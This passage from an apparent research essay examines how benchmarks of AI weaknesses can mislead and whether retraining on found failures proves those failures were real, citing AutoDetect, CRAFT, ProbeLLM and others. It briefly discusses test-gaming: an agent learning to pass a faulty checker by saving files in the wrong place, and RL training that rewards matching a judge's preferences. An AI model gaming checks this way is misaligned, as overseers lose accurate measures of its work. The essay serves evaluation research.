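Δ(all) = (1 − W) × Δ(kept) + W × Δ(left out).

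In the example of A and B, the benchmark leaves out 800 of the 1,000 questions, so W is 0.8. B leads by 50 points on the 200 that remain. On the omitted 800, A scores 100% and B scores 87.5%, so B trails by 12.5 points. B's overall lead is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 12.5, which is zero.

The omitted questions can change a ranking even when no model helped choose them. WN18RR tests programs that predict missing links between word meanings, and it covers 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings that fit its stated relations. When Li added the rest as possible answers, one of 15 comparisons between programs reversed. The reversal appeared on only one of two common measures and disappeared when Li adjusted for how rare the added meanings were.

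A finder usually has the responses needed for part of this calculation, because it records the tests that the target passed. If a researcher publishes only the failures, other people can't make the correction. Publishing the passed tests as well would help, but the benchmark's makers would still need a random sample of the tasks they want the ranking to describe.

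## Whether repairing a weakness shows that it was real

A developer can also train the target model on the failures that were found. Some researchers treat a successful repair as evidence that the weakness was real. They argue that if this training improves the model on tests the finder had no part in, the failures must have pointed to something the model lacked.

The tests have to be independent because a model can learn to pass a faulty one. Suppose the checker for the unsaved report looks in the wrong folder, so an agent that saves the file where the user asked fails. With enough training on these failures, the agent will pass every test by saving its reports in the wrong folder, and the developer will have made it worse while trying to repair a weakness it never had.

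### Fine-tuning on AutoDetect's questions

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned six models (trained them further) to imitate GPT-4's reference answers to about 1,000 questions from AutoDetect's search. They then tested the models on existing benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models before and after training.

| Model | Instruction following (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval) |
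|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.3 → 42.5 | 18.9 → 25.9 | 2.5 → 4.7 | 13.4 → 18.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.2 → 51.8 | 51.9 → 65.0 | 6.5 → 12.6 | 31.7 → 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.2 → 54.3 | 42.9 → 54.8 | 4.5 → 12.6 | 32.9 → 40.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.9 → 79.1 | 92.2 → 92.4 | 42.3 → 46.9 | 79.3 → 81.1 |

All six models improved on every benchmark. Llama 3 70B gained almost nothing on GSM8K, but a failed repair like this is weak evidence that a weakness wasn't real. The model already solved most of GSM8K, which consists of word problems, while AutoDetect found that strong models often failed at simple geometry. Llama 3 70B was also closer to GPT-4's level, so it had less to learn from GPT-4's answers.

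The gains are evidence for the collection of questions as a whole, but they don't show that each failure was real. If reference answers were wrong as often in the training data as in the human audit, about 130 of the 1,000 reference answers used for training were wrong, and the models improved anyway. Cheng and colleagues also don't say that they trained only on failures, and the search produces some questions that the target answers well, so the training data may include those too.

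AutoDetect compared its questions with those from other methods by training Llama 2 7B on each set with the same settings. On GSM8K, the model gained 7.0 points from AutoDetect's questions and 2.6 from those of Self-Instruct, which doesn't look for weaknesses. This suggests that AutoDetect's questions were better for training, but not that they were better because they exposed failures. In coding, the model had failed far more of OPRO's questions than of Self-Instruct's, yet training on OPRO's questions raised its HumanEval score by only 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for Self-Instruct's. AutoDetect's more even coverage of each subject may explain much of its advantage.

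In a more direct test, Llama 2 7B improved more when trained on questions from AutoDetect's search of Llama 2 7B than on questions from its search of GPT-3.5. Both sets came from the same method, so the difference is hard to attribute to GPT-4's answers or to AutoDetect's general style. But questions that challenged GPT-3.5 may have been too hard for a much weaker model to learn from. Questions from a search of Mistral 7B, which is closer in ability to Llama 2 7B, would make a fairer comparison.

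Cheng and colleagues also repeated the cycle of searching and training three times with Llama 2 13B. Its IFEval score rose from 34.3 to 43.3, then to 45.4 and 47.1. The rate at which AutoDetect found instruction-following failures fell from 50.2% to 43.4%, which they take as a sign that the training worked. But in their main experiment, the rate for the same model was 39.7% before any training. Unless they calculated the two starting rates differently, the search varies too much from run to run for a seven-point drop to mean much. The IFEval scores are better evidence that the training worked.

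### Does choosing weaknesses help?

A developer who trains on found failures gives the model extra practice and, usually, a stronger model's answers. To learn whether the weaknesses mattered, researchers have to give a second copy of the model the same amount of similar data that doesn't target them:

effect of targeting = gain from targeted data − gain from untargeted data.

Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree to find a model's weaknesses on part of a benchmark, had a language model write questions and answers about those weaknesses, trained the model on them, and tested it on the rest of the benchmark. For comparison, they generated the same amount of data from a general description of the benchmark. They repeated each experiment five times, with Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and a DeepSeek model on data-science code. In both, the data based on EvalTree's weaknesses led to the highest accuracy.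 It also beat data based on weaknesses listed by two other methods, so a more accurate diagnosis seems to have produced better training data. But the questions used to find the weaknesses and those used to test the repair came from the same benchmark, so this doesn't show that the improvement carries over to other kinds of test.

In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. CRAFT starts from rubrics, which list the separate requirements a good answer must meet, such as citing the right law. It groups 20,443 of these requirements by the ability they need and finds the groups where the target model does worst. The researchers then generated about 1,000 training examples for those groups, for EvalTree's weaknesses and for randomly chosen questions, with the same teacher model writing all the answers. They tested four models on 13 legal and financial benchmarks, none of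 which used long answers as the original rubric questions did.

CRAFT's average score was higher than random data's in all eight combinations of model and subject, by 0.3 to 8.4 points, with a mean difference of 3.1 points. EvalTree's mean difference was only 0.7 points, and it did worse than random data in three of the eight combinations. The weaknesses EvalTree found may therefore be less useful outside the benchmark where it found them.

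CRAFT's result is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. The random data also lacked CRAFT's organised descriptions of abilities, and those descriptions could have improved the training questions even if CRAFT had chosen the wrong weaknesses. A better control would use the same descriptions but pick groups at random, or pick groups where the model does well. Gupta and colleagues report variation across repeated answers by each trained model, not across repeated training runs. On the legal benchmarks, CRAFT's score for one Qwen model was 53.0 in the main experiment and 50.4 in a later comparison. This 2.6-point difference is nearly as large as CRAFT's 3.1-point lead over random data for the same model.

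Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of targeting weaknesses, and finds that it adds little. The company trained a small model to answer questions about industrial products. One version got 25,000 questions that the model had tended to answer badly in eight attempts, another got 25,000 chosen uniformly, and a third got only ordinary documents. A language model graded their answers to 5,000 new questions, and the average scores were 2.217, 2.206 and 2.159 out of 5. Adding questions and answers therefore raised the average by 0.047 points, and targeting weaknesses raised it by another 0.011.

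This doesn't show that the weaknesses were false. With an average score near 2, the model probably did badly on many of the uniformly chosen questions too, so the two training sets may have been similar. Targeting might matter more for a strong model with a few isolated weaknesses. A test limited to new questions about those weaknesses could also show a larger difference.

An older experiment with human question-writers separates the effect of failure from the effect of difficulty. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool a model. The table shows how another model, RoBERTa, performed after training on the same number of questions of each kind.

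| Training questions | Correct on questions that fooled BERT | Correct on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 74.4% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |

Most of the improvement on hard questions came from training on questions that people had written to be hard. Keeping only the questions the model failed added 1.2 points on hard questions but lowered the score on ordinary ones by 4.6 points. Across 12 other datasets, training on questions meant to fool a model usually led to worse results than training on ordinary ones. A model can therefore improve on the failures a search finds while getting worse at most other things.

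Which kind of training question works better may depend on how much data is collected. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) found that ordinary questions worked best for the first four rounds of collection, but questions written to fool the latest model worked best over 20 rounds. On datasets from other sources, models trained on the two kinds did about equally well.

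### Reinforcement learning on found failures

Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on the failures ProbeLLM had found. Each model answered every training question eight times, and GPT-5.2 gave a reward of 1 to each answer it judged correct and 0 to the rest. The researchers mixed in questions the model had already answered correctly, to keep it from forgetting what it knew.

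They tested the models on other questions that ProbeLLM had found, most of which the models had got wrong before training. Scores improved as the training set grew to 150 or 200 questions, then levelled off or dropped slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets contained too many similar failures. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same.

The stable scores show that the training did no obvious damage. But the argument from repair requires improvement on independent tests, and the models improved only on questions from the same finder. ProbeLLM generates many questions by varying earlier ones, so some test questions may have been near copies of training questions. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all variations of a question in the same set.

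In this kind of training, the model never sees a reference answer, so it can't simply copy one, but it can learn the judge's preferences. If GPT-5.2 accepts a certain style of answer too readily, or the answer key contains a mistake, the training rewards the model for matching that style or mistake. The score on ProbeLLM's questions then rises even though the model hasn't become more accurate.

Reinforcement learning can also raise scores without teaching the model anything about the questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, describes an experiment where random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already been trained on the benchmark and that reinforcement learning mostly helped it adapt to the format of the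 prompts. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that told it to solve a mathematics problem but had random text in place of the problem. In the best of 32 runs, its accuracy on newly generated mathematics problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that training can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't fully use.

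The best run was far from typical. In a related experiment, one group of 16 runs had a best score of 80.0% but an average gain of only 4.5 points. Anyone who uses a repair as evidence therefore needs to report several training runs.

Huang and colleagues don't describe running their experiment with random rewards or with questions that ProbeLLM hadn't selected. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, which is some evidence that the training didn't release unused ability in general, since that would probably have raised those scores too. The improvement could still have come from practice with ProbeLLM's style of question.

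*SwS* (2025) partly controls for the effect of practice. It generates new mathematics problems similar to those a model consistently fails, then trains the model on the old and new problems together. This model solved more of the problems it had previously failed than one that continued to train on the old problems alone, with the largest gain, 20%, in intermediate algebra. The model trained on both sets saw each old problem only a quarter as often, so its gain didn't come from repeating them. However, new problems on any subject might have helped.

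### What each comparison can rule out

No single control deals with all the alternative explanations. The table shows which comparisons would help and who has made them.

| Other explanation for the gain | Comparison that tests it | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| The model copied a stronger model's answers | Untargeted questions with answers from the same model | Zeng and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues; *IndustryLLM* |
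| The model had more practice | The same amount of untargeted data on the same subject | The same three; *SwS* in part |
| The questions were harder or more varied | Equally hard and varied questions that the target passed | Kaushik and colleagues in part |
| The questions suit any model of this ability | Failures found in a different model of similar ability | Cheng and colleagues, but with a stronger model |
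| The model learned the judge's preferences | Independent tests with fixed answers | Cheng, Zeng and Gupta, with their colleagues |
| Training brought out unused ability | The same questions with random rewards | None of the weakness-finding studies |

To test the unsaved-report weakness, a developer could train one copy of the agent on tasks that require a file and another on the same number of ordinary tasks, using solutions from the same model for both. Suppose the original agent fails to save the report in 30% of new file tasks, compared with 20% after ordinary training and 5% after targeted training. Then 10 points of the 25-point improvement come from extra training in general and 15 from targeting. The developer should also test both copies on tasks that need only a message, because an agent trained to save files may start producing files that nobody asked for.

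### Evidence from real use

Even a well-controlled repair doesn't show that users ever encountered the weakness, and there is little published evidence on whether they did. AutoDetect, EvalTree, ProbeLLM and CRAFT don't compare the weaknesses they found with user complaints or incident records, or report that the target model's developer confirmed them.

The closest evidence comes from collections of real requests. Zeng and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model on 10,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and used EvalTree to find the kinds of request where Llama did worse. Llama generally did worse on the same kinds of request in two other collections. These weaknesses concern things people actually ask for, but GPT-4o mini judged the answers, so the result doesn't show that the users would have been dissatisfied.

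Users' judgments can mislead too. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 appeared weak at inclusive and ethical communication, ranking below much less capable models. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Training GPT-4 to win those votes would have raised its score by making it more willing to produce toxic text.

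Alibaba tested IndustryLLM on real customers in a randomised trial with about 100,000 users a day in each group. The value of sales rose by 4.25% and the number of satisfied inquiries by 8.3%. However, the trial compared complete systems, and the new one also answered in 1.5 seconds instead of six or seven, so these figures don't show how much the training on weaknesses contributed. The company's smaller experiment suggests that it contributed little.

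A company could run a more informative trial by giving half its users an agent trained on the failures found and the other half an agent with the same amount of ordinary training. For the unsaved report, a program could count the required files missing in each group. This would be better than counting complaints, because users report only the failures they notice. They would easily notice a missing file but might not notice a wrong total in a saved report for months.
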